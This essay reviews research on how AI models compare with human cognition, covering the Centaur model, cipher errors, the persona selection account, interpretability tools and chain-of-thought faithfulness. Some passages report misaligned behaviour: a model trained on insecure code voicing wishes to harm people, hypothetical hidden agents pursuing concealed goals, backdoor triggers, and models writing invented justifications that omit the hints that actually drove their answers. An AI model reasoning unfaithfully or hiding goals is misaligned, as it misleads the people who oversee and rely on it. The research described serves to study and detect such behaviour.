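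Researchers score such a prediction as −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. A confident correct prediction scores close to 0, and guessing evenly between two options scores ln 2, or about 0.69. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports an average score of 0.51 for Centaur on the two-step task, in which people make repeated choices for rewards whose probabilities drift over time. That corresponds to a probability of about 60% (e^−0.51) for a typical choice. This is better than guessing, and people may be too erratic for any model to do much better.

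Critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that it thinks like a person. They point out, among other things, that before each prediction Centaur receives everything the participant has done so far. Those earlier choices already reflect the person's reasoning. If someone has picked the left-hand slot machine eight times running, a model can do well by predicting a ninth, without working out why anyone would prefer that machine.

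*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) took this help away by making Centaur produce whole runs of choices itself. In the horizon task, a player gets either one free choice or six. People with six choices have more reason to try an uncertain option first, because they can use what they learn. Centaur did not explore more when it had six choices, although it had trained on this task. It also did badly on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which it had not trained on. Players must discover a sorting rule that later changes without warning. Centaur kept using old rules, and abandoned rules that still worked, much more often than people do.

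Centaur's behaviour sometimes matches people's. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* notes that Centaur's unaided runs on the two-step task reproduced a division found among people, between those who mostly repeat whatever was rewarded and those who plan using what they know of the task's structure.

Other objections concern limits that people have and Centaur lacks. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports tests in which Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed greatly from those of people. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that it recalled more digits than people do and gave superhuman reaction times. People forget digits because their working memory is small, whereas a language model has its whole input available at every step. If Centaur matches a person on a task where memory matters, it probably does so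 through a different process.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, question whether Centaur understands its instructions or relies on superficial statistical cues. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) complains more generally that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought and so could at most unify the prediction of behaviour. This seems right, but a good predictor without a theory can still help people to find one. In a case study, Centaur's developers looked for choices that it predicted correctly and a simple psychological model missed. They used these choices to revise the simple model, which then predicted as well as Centaur and remained easy to understand. Used this way, Centaur shows how much of human behaviour is predictable, and researchers need not assume anything about how it reasons.

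### The pull of probable words

All these comparisons start from human behaviour and look for it in models. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started instead from the models' training, in which they learn to predict the next word (autoregression). They asked what mistakes to expect when a system trained this way is given other tasks. They predicted that it would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

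Decoding a simple cipher is such a task. In the rot-13 cipher, each letter moves 13 places along the alphabet, so A becomes N. Moving every letter back 13 places recovers any message. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 a coded sentence containing "Naanguba", which decodes to the unusual name "Annathon". GPT-4 wrote "Annabeth", getting the first four letters right but replacing the rest with the ending of a real name. In the same sentence, it turned "Copyright" into "Prophetic".

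The researchers explain the error with Bayes' rule. Let x be the coded text and y a possible decoding. The probability of y given x is proportional to

P(x | y) × P(y),

where the first factor measures how well y fits the code and the second how likely y is as a piece of writing. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every y except the right one, so the second has no influence. But a network that learned the cipher from examples has only a rough version of the first factor, which leaves several candidates with some probability. Suppose that "Annathon" fits the code 100 times better than "Annabeth" by the network's rough reckoning, but that "Annabeth" is 1,000 times more common in writing. (Both numbers are invented.) The product then favours "Annabeth" by ten to one. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that a model computes these two factors separately. Theirs is an account of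 the problem that the model's training has fitted it to solve, at what Marr called the computational level.

GPT-4 did better on two tasks when the correct answer was an ordinary sentence than when it was an unlikely one. When decoding a cipher, it got 51% of ordinary sentences right but only 13% of unlikely ones, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" These were made from ordinary sentences by swapping some words for unlikely ones of the same length and then shuffling the words. When reversing the order of a list of words, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time if the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was an unlikely one. Ignorance of spelling can't explain the cipher results, since GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of 1,000 test words.

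How well an AI system does a task also depends on how common the task is. Rot-13, a code that shifts each letter by 13 places, is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12, because people use it to hide spoilers in online forums. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from rot-13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the answer wrong when the numbers were changed to 7/5 and 31. A person who can count back 13 letters can presumably count back 12, and would notice if the result had little in common with the code.

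These errors look non-human, but like the content effects, they occur when expectations about what is likely interfere with a task that depends only on form. People expect students not to be professors, and this distorts their logic. GPT-4 also learned in training which strings of words are likely, and this distorted its decoding. A similar weakness can therefore produce a familiar error on one task and a bizarre one on another.

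### What changed with reasoning models

GPT-4 usually had to give its answer at once, but writing out the steps doesn't always fix the problem. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes GPT-4o decoding the meaningless text "udnler coptzh" by moving each letter back three places. The correct result is "rakibo zlmqwe". GPT-4o wrote out the steps correctly but then answered "ranker zlmqwe", getting the second word right and replacing the first with a real English word.

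OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was one of the first models trained specifically to reason at length. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of their earlier tests on an early version of it (*When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, 2024). It did much better overall than earlier models, and it had little trouble with rare versions of a task unless the researchers made the problems harder. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

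The amount that o1 wrote before answering showed the effect even where its accuracy did not. It formed acronyms from the first letters of a list of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time, but it needed far more text for the second letters. Today's models are much stronger than o1 and may get short ciphers right whatever the message, but a perfect score would not show that likely and unlikely answers were equally easy for them.

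Reasoning models from 2025 still had trouble with harder ciphers. *CipherBank* (2025) classified the errors of several models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and found that all of them often got names wrong in two of its ciphers. If models are influenced by how probable words are, we would expect them to struggle with names, because the rest of the sentence gives little help in guessing a name. A wrong name is also harder to notice for the same reason, so these errors are consistent with the influence of probable words but don't confirm it.

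### An author and a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an account of how one system can have a recognisably human manner and also make strange mistakes. In this account, a model that has learned to predict text can imitate many characters, and further training, called post-training, selects the helpful Assistant from among them. The paper compares the model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. Ordinary psychological terms can fit the character, whether or not they fit the author.

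Marks and colleagues' best evidence comes from an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code in reply to simple requests began to express a wish to harm people in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They suggest that training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it, and someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is probably malicious. As this explanation predicts, the effect disappears when the request explicitly asks for insecure code, since supplying it is then merely obliging. Marks and colleagues also point to models that write about "our ancestors", and to a Claude model running a vending-machine business that told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

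On this account, the Assistant's strange mistakes come from the limits of the model that writes it. A novelist who thinks that water boils at 50°C will write a chemist who thinks so too, without meaning the chemist to be ignorant. Marks and colleagues use this idea to explain why a model that is good at advanced mathematics has answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because one can attribute any non-human behaviour to a lack of ability. It would be more convincing if researchers checked each time that the model also lacks the ability when it is not playing the Assistant. The theory also mainly concerns the Assistant's character and intentions, and explains little about how the model adds numbers or decodes a cipher, so a human-like Assistant could depend on very unfamiliar methods.

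On the rival Shoggoth view, the agent behind the Assistant could stop playing that character whenever its own goals required it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic describe several positions between this view and the view that the model is a neutral simulator. For example, post-training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between characters. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users talking, it could learn to change character whenever a user lost interest. The system as a whole would then pursue a goal that none of its characters had.

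A model's behaviour outside conversations should help to separate these views, since a hidden agent would have no reason to confine its goals to the Assistant's lines. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting. It continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, as a pure predictor of text might. In another test, which had a different result, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin flip. Heads meant that the Assistant would get a harmless probability problem, and tails meant that it would get a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many variants of the test, the model before post-training typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

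Post-training changed more than the Assistant's own lines, so a strict version of the simulator view is probably wrong. But the preference that showed up elsewhere was still the Assistant's, which fits both views. The underlying agent may have come to share it, as a believer in the Shoggoth could argue, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to other characters, as a believer in the simulator could. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to find a system that steadily pursues, across different characters and settings, something that the Assistant does not want and no character in the text would want. Marks and colleagues report no such case, though a capable agent with something to hide might avoid producing one.

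A model's words alone may not be enough to show how it produced them. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that developers have trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might simulate a knowledgeable character who lies, or one whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who answers honestly. Both characters could give the same reply, so one would have to look inside the model to find out which of them produced it.

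The answer may also change as post-training grows. Programs that learned chess and Go only by playing, without any human games, are very good at winning, although they are not based on any human character. It is unclear whether post-training similarly gives language models new abilities or mostly brings out old ones. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Their impression is that psychological descriptions of Claude worked as well at the end of 2025 as at the start, although post-training had expanded a great deal. Researchers could test this by predicting what a person with the Assistant's character would do in new situations and checking whether the predictions become less accurate from one model to the next.

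## What methods have researchers found inside AI models?

According to Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the methods a language model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Interpretability researchers study a model's internals to try to work out how it produces its outputs. They observe its activations, but to show that the model uses a particular method, they also have to change something inside it and check that the output changes as it would if the model used that method.

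### Soccer and rugby

In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered "Soccer", they found a pattern in its activations associated with that word. This didn't prove that the pattern influenced the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares a pattern that has no influence to a scoreboard, which follows a game without affecting it. To test for influence, the researchers replaced the soccer pattern with an equally strong rugby pattern and left everything else unchanged. Claude then said it had been thinking of rugby, which indicates that the pattern did affect its answer.

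Many claims about what happens inside a model rest on tests like this one. Researchers find a pattern, predict what the model will do if they remove it (called ablation) or replace it with another, and then make the change. More specific predictions give more convincing results, because almost any damage to a network can change its answer, but few changes would make it answer "Rugby". Researchers also make changes of the same size in random directions, to check that the effect comes from the pattern and not just from disturbing the network.

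A successful edit shows that the model can use the pattern, but does not rule out other ways of reaching the same answer. The edit may also put the model into a state that it would never reach by itself.

### Adding on a clock face

Researchers have come closest to a complete account of a network's method in very small networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to do modular addition, where the count restarts from zero at a fixed number, like the hours on a clock. Transformers are also the type of network behind today's language models. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) mentions modular addition with 113 elements, which is like a clock with 113 hours.

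The networks turned each number into an angle and added by rotation. On a clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 o'clock is at 210 degrees, and adding eight hours rotates the hand another 240. The total is 450 degrees, which is a full turn of 360 plus 90, and 90 degrees is 3 o'clock.

A network can do this with two numbers for each position, the cosine and sine of its angle. If the clock's hand has a length of 1, the cosine is how far its tip is above the centre, and the sine is how far the tip is to the right. School trigonometry gives the position of the sum:

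cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

For 7, the cosine is about −0.87 and the sine is −0.5. For 8, the cosine is −0.5 and the sine is about −0.87. The first formula then gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0, and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. This puts the tip of the hand level with the centre and 1 unit to the right, so it points at 3. The calculation needs only multiplication, addition and subtraction. Passing 12 needs no extra step, because sines and cosines repeat after every full turn.

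The network still has to turn this position back into a number. As *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes, it uses another trigonometric identity, which gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(a + b − c) = cos(a + b) × cos c + sin(a + b) × sin c

The score is highest, at 1, when c is correct. In the example, 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.87. But on a clock with 113 hours, neighbouring numbers are only about 3 degrees apart, and the number next to the right answer scores 0.998. The network therefore uses several clocks that run at different speeds. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight. If each step on a clock is 40 times as large, the neighbouring number is about 127 degrees away and scores −0.61. The right answer scores 1 on every clock,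 while each wrong answer scores badly on some of them, so the right answer has clearly the highest total.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by analysing the network's weights and activations and by removing particular frequencies, which are the speeds of the clocks. If the network adds by rotation, it should fail when the frequencies its clocks use are removed, but still work when others are.

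Networks trained on this kind of addition first memorise the sums in their training data and fail on all others. Much later, and apparently all at once, they start to get new sums right, which researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation method had been developing gradually, and that training later removed the memorised answers. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes this as a case of competence without performance. For a time the network contained a general method of addition but still did badly on new sums, because the memorised answers interfered.

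Not all networks learn modular addition this way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* reviews research in which different training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms, and Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Zhong and colleagues in which one network ran several mechanisms at once. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* nevertheless proposes that all these networks share an algorithm at a more abstract level. Both can be right, because whether two methods count as the same depends on how detailed the description is.

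Researchers have also found rotation outside these small networks. Engels and colleagues, cited by Pierucci and colleagues, found that language models represent weekdays and months in circles and use the circles for modular arithmetic, which would help with a question such as which day comes four days after Friday. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator trained to do modular addition with pictures of numbers relied on the same trigonometric identities.

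The details of the method are non-human, since people don't multiply cosines to work out the time, but the idea behind it is easy to grasp. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes it as representing numbers as rotations and composing the rotations. It helped researchers to recognise the formulas that mathematicians had known them long before anyone trained a network. They might have found it much harder to identify an equally good method that relied on mathematics nobody had yet developed.

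### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A commercial language model is far too large to trace in such detail, so Anthropic's researchers work with a simplified stand-in. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced some of a model's components with more interpretable ones trained to imitate the originals. The replacements compute with features, patterns that tend to be active for one recognisable kind of input, such as numbers ending in 6. For a given prompt, the researchers can then draw a graph of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

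In 2025 Anthropic used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimated the size of the sum and one that worked out its last digit. A blogger's review of the study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model – Review*, describes a feature that is active when the inputs end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. The feature reminded the reviewer of memorising multiplication tables.

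An estimate and a last digit are enough to determine the answer, because exactly one of any ten consecutive whole numbers ends in 5. For instance, if the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer has to be 95. Neither path needs to carry a one from the units to the tens.

When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, however, its reply described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the one, and adding the tens. The model had learned to add by predicting correct sums and to explain addition from people's explanations, so its explanation need not match its method. Nothing suggests that it was hiding its real method. It gave this explanation after answering, though, and the steps a model writes before it answers may be either more accurate or less accurate.

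Its mistakes might not have revealed the method either. A child who forgets to carry the one gets 85. A model whose estimate is a little too low would also get 85, since the last digit would still be right. Someone who saw only that answer could easily conclude that the model tried to carry and failed.

The two paths resemble reasoning that people can do. A shopper checking a bill might reason that 36 and 59 come to a bit over 90 and that the total must end in 5, though few people would rely on this instead of adding the numbers up. The model is unusual because it does both parts at once, without writing them out, and its explanation then describes a different method.

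The same study found even more familiar reasoning. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first represented Texas and then answered "Austin", and the researchers could find and alter its representation of Texas. When it wrote rhyming verse, it identified possible rhymes before it began a line and then built the line towards one of them. After a first line ending in "grab it", for example, it already had "rabbit" as a candidate for the end of the second. People often write verse this way, but such planning is more surprising in a system that produces one word at a time.

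All these graphs describe the stand-in. A component trained to imitate another can produce nearly the same output in a different way, so a graph may show steps that the real model never takes. The researchers therefore treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing activations in the real model. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so the graph for 36 + 59 doesn't show that the model adds all numbers this way.

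### Words a model doesn't say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for activation patterns that represent what a model could put into words, whether or not it does.

Their technique measures how a tiny change to the activations at one layer would affect the final layer, from which the model chooses its words. It includes effects on later words as well as the next one. Mathematicians call a table of such effects a Jacobian, so the researchers named the technique the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ they averaged the table over a thousand passages of text:

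J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the list of activations at layer ℓ, and h_final is the list at the final layer. Multiplying h_ℓ by J_ℓ and then applying the model's normal last step scores every item in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that these activations would, on average, lead the model to produce at some point. Without the averaging, the lens would also pick up patterns that lead to a word in just one passage.

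Each item in the vocabulary has its own pattern at each layer, and the J-space consists of combinations of a small number of these patterns. It includes the soccer and rugby patterns, as well as the pattern for "spider", which appears when Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

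The researchers repeated this kind of swap on 50 questions with a hidden step. The answer changed to match the swap in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Swapping the hidden steps took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers themselves. This suggests that the model works out the animal first and then its number of legs, and that the swap does not change the answer directly through a trace of "8" in the pattern for "spider".

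The lens can also show several steps in order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers of Opus 4.5. A person would probably go through the same numbers, but the lens shows only the result of each step, and the model could add 4 and 17 in a way that no person would. Number words were also among the hardest concepts to swap. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or that its patterns for them may not match the ones the lens detects.

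### A small part with a large effect

The J-space accounts for only a small part of what happens inside the model, but it can strongly affect the model's answers. About 25 of its patterns are meaningfully active at a time, and they explain at most 10% of the variance in the activations (how much the activations differ from case to case). The researchers split the model's representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space, with 6–7% of the variance, and a part outside it, with the rest. They then repeated the experiment in which the model names a sport or some other item. Swapping the part inside the J-space brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for an equally strong swap of the part outside.

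Much of what a model does well bypasses the J-space. In one test, researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

Claude also used information about line length in two ways. When continuing text with fixed-width lines, it broke the lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and altering them changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same change did not affect where Claude broke the lines. So the model can use a line's length without having it available to report, much as people can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules.

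The researchers also removed the ten most active J-space patterns at each point in a text, except those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version, accuracy fell almost to zero on questions with a hidden step but hardly changed on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on mathematical word problems fell much less if the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then contained what the model would otherwise have had to hold in the J-space.

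The lens alone can't show whether Claude reasons in words, because it was designed to find patterns that lead to words and would miss any others. The swaps are better evidence that it does, since they would have had little effect if the important steps had happened in patterns the lens misses. But the swaps often failed. In a test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the model gave the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved concepts that had barely shown up in the lens, so the model probably represents some of what it reasons about in a form the lens does not capture.

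The lens is also limited to concepts that the model's vocabulary contains as a single item, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they fit together. Its results are mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of the layers, and the researchers don't know whether the lens fails there or those layers contain nothing the model could put into words. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own models, although Neel Nanda, who now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has independently replicated some of the findings on a model with publicly available weights.

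### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a tool that describes activations in whole sentences, which can state how concepts are related, whereas a list such as "spider, legs, eight" leaves the reader to guess. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built the tool from two copies of the model under study, as they report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations from a single point and writes a description of them. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an approximation of the activations. The researchers trained the two together to make this approximation as close as possible to the original. If the approximation is close, the description must somehow contain much of the information in the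 activations.

They scored the reconstructions by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a description that helps no more than guessing the mean scores 0. The autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, each for one layer of the model. This is a much larger share of the variance than the J-space covers. But if 6–7% of the variance can determine what a model reports, as in the J-space experiments, the 20–40% that an autoencoder misses could also contain something important.

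Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions by editing them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line about a carrot that ends in "grab it", and the verbalizer's description suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme it with "rabbit". In the description, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the lines made little sense.

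Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the edit might simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked the model for an odd number, but its instructions also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. When they changed the description so that even numbers brought a penalty instead, the model became much more likely to give an odd number. The edit had changed how the model treated the reward, and this changed its choice of number. The researchers caution that the model's behaviour in this set-up depends on small details.

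Researchers can also use one method to check another. In a test of Opus 4.6, they rigged a calculating tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it used the tool. A graph of the model's features supported this, and showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

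The descriptions are often wrong in their details. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the text did not mention. The researchers found that general themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims that recurred at several points in a text were more likely to be true. However, they can only check claims about the text, and a false claim about what the model is thinking would be much harder to catch.

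A description can score well on reconstruction without being readable or true. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving, so the two copies were evidently passing information some other way. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries. They then checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French, which made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

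Even an accurate description of a model's activations covers only what they contain at one point, not how the model computes with them. For example, an autoencoder might show that a model represents the sum 95 before writing it, but it could not show that one path estimated the sum's size while another determined the last digit.

### Labels that people supply

People can understand all the methods described in these studies, partly because of how researchers search. Pierucci and colleagues point out that most interpretability research starts with a property people have already named, such as truthfulness or refusal, and looks for it in the model. A common tool is the probe, a simple program that learns to detect a property from the model's activations, using training examples that researchers have to label. A probe can also detect information that the model contains but never uses.

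The newer tools need fewer labels but still depend on human language. The Jacobian lens expresses everything in the model's vocabulary. The natural language autoencoder learned its style from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had asked Opus to focus on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, and that a model may be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model trained to misbehave when a secret trigger appears may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other techniques can detect it.

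Such tools are good at finding what models and people have in common, but they give little idea of how much else is inside the models. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes get words from the lens that make no sense to them. These words may reflect noise, concepts with no single-word name, or something meaningful that the researchers fail to recognise.

Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers can study such a pattern before they know what it means. As with the pattern for "soccer", they can record when it is active, remove it and measure how the model's behaviour changes. If the model then fails at a particular kind of problem, they have learned that it uses the pattern for such problems.

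## Does the text a model writes while reasoning show how it reasons?

Few people can examine a model's activations, but many can read its chain of thought. What they can learn from it depends on three properties. A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reflects what led the model to its answer, and legible to the degree that a person can follow it. It is necessary if the model could not have reached the answer without writing it.

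A model's written reasoning can be legible, faithful or necessary without being either of the others. Suppose three models add the numbers from 1 to 100. The first has memorised the answer, 5,050, but writes a clear explanation about pairing the numbers. Its text is legible, but it doesn't reflect what the model did, and the model didn't need it. The second pairs the numbers entirely in its activations and also records the steps in a shorthand that nobody can decode. Its text is faithful but neither legible nor necessary. The third writes a row of dots and gets the sum right only when it can write them, because the network does extra calculation while producing each dot. The dots are necessary, but a reader can't learn anything about the method from them.

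Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its addition of 36 and 59 as the method taught in school, which was easy to follow but was not how it had reached the sum. However, the model wrote that explanation after answering, and text written before an answer can at least influence the answer.

### Hints that go unmentioned

To measure faithfulness, researchers need to know something about what caused a model's answer, and one way is to supply a cause themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If models switch to the hinted answer much more often than to any other, the hint is probably responsible. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

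Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known experiment of this kind in April 2025. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The researchers also ran an experiment in which they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often invented arguments for those answers without mentioning the hints.

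The percentages vary a great deal between experiments. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 described the influence of a hint 59% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that it did so 74.8% of the time, which still leaves out the hint in about a quarter of the cases where it mattered. *Lie to Me* suggests that its result may differ from Anthropic's because its hints were more explicit, its criteria for a mention were broader, and the developer may have updated the model in between. A single percentage is therefore a poor measure of how faithful R1 is. Comparisons within one experiment are more useful. Chua and Evans found that a DeepSeek model without reasoning training described the hint's influence only 7% of the time, compared with R1's 59%.

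*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found low rates of unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts, without artificial planted hints.

A chain of thought may leave out a hint and still be partly faithful. If a model reads that the answer is A, it may consider A first, find a real argument for it and stop there. The argument it writes down did lead to the answer, even though the hint determined which argument it looked for. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that not every unmentioned hint should count as unfaithfulness, because a network's computation may not translate neatly into a step-by-step account. According to Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that for some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

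This objection weakens the evidence from the low percentages, but it doesn't address the invented arguments. Someone who reads a fluent argument for a wrong answer and doesn't know about the hint will misunderstand why the model chose that answer.

### Clues that take some working out

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, pointed out that the hints in these experiments were very easy to use. It proposed treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than as the model's description of its own reasoning. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing anything, so it doesn't need to write the hint down. If it has to work out what a hint means, some of that work should appear in the text.

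METR tested this with 131 clues, some simple and some complicated. One was an email exchange with a puzzle about a donkey that bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8. A later email gave the target answer as the puzzle's solution plus 4, so the model had to find 11 and then 15. The questions were maths problems with whole-number answers. METR used only problems that the model had failed in ten out of ten attempts, so a correct answer was very unlikely to come from guessing or from solving the problem without the clue.

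METR also estimated the probability that the model assigned to each clue's correct solution when it had to answer immediately. METR called a clue trivial if this probability was at least 99%, and concluded that the model needed a chain of thought to use the clue if the probability was at most 1%. The three clues that METR copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were trivial for every model.

The results depend on what counts as faithful. A strict definition requires the model to acknowledge that it used the clue, which models often failed to do even when the clue was complex. METR's relaxed definition also accepts a chain of thought that contains every major step from the clue to the answer. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", a model might write that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, and then add 7. This would fail the strict definition because it misstates the source of the calculation,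 but pass the relaxed one because it shows the steps. METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without writing out their reasoning, and found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed test.

METR then gave the chains of thought to another model, OpenAI's o3, without showing it the clues, and asked whether each answer came from a clue. o3 identified 99.3% of the cases where a clue was responsible and correctly ruled out a clue in 96.2% of the others. It did almost as well on trivial clues, which the models often didn't mention. A reader can notice, for example, that a model struggles with a problem for a page and then states the right number without deriving it.

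The comparison is imperfect because the problems that models solved with clues were harder than those they solved without them, and o3 could see the problems. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. Still, the main result makes sense. A chain of thought is a poor guide to influences that a model can process without writing out its reasoning, but a much better guide to reasoning that the model can't do without writing it out.

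### Dots and borrowed steps

A model sometimes needs to write out intermediate steps because its network has a fixed number of layers, around 100 in the most advanced models according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. If a problem takes more successive steps than one pass through the layers allows, the model can write down an intermediate result, which then enters the bottom layer as new input, and continue from there. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that transformers can't solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass.

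However, the text a model needs may be meaningless. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers replaced the chain of thought with a repeated filler symbol. Models lost very little accuracy on a version of 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Each filler symbol gives the network another position at which to calculate, so it can check different trios in parallel. Filler should help much less when each step depends on the one before, because a filler symbol, unlike a written number, can't carry a result from the network's top layer back to the bottom.

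Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models to solve mazes by writing a record of a search, called a trace, followed by the path. They then replaced some of the traces in the training data with traces from other mazes. The models found fewer correct paths when a small share of the traces was replaced. As that share grew, their accuracy recovered and eventually matched or exceeded that of models trained on the right traces, even though the traces they wrote became less and less valid.

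Stechly and colleagues conclude that traces need to be consistent, not correct, to improve accuracy. A model trained on mostly good traces may learn to rely on them and make mistakes when one is bad. A model trained only on swapped traces may learn to ignore their content and use them much as it would dots. This would explain the dip, though other explanations are possible.

Some of the same researchers report a similar result for question answering. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues describe how models trained on incorrect steps paired with correct answers outperformed models trained on correct steps. They argue that people should not call such intermediate text "thinking".

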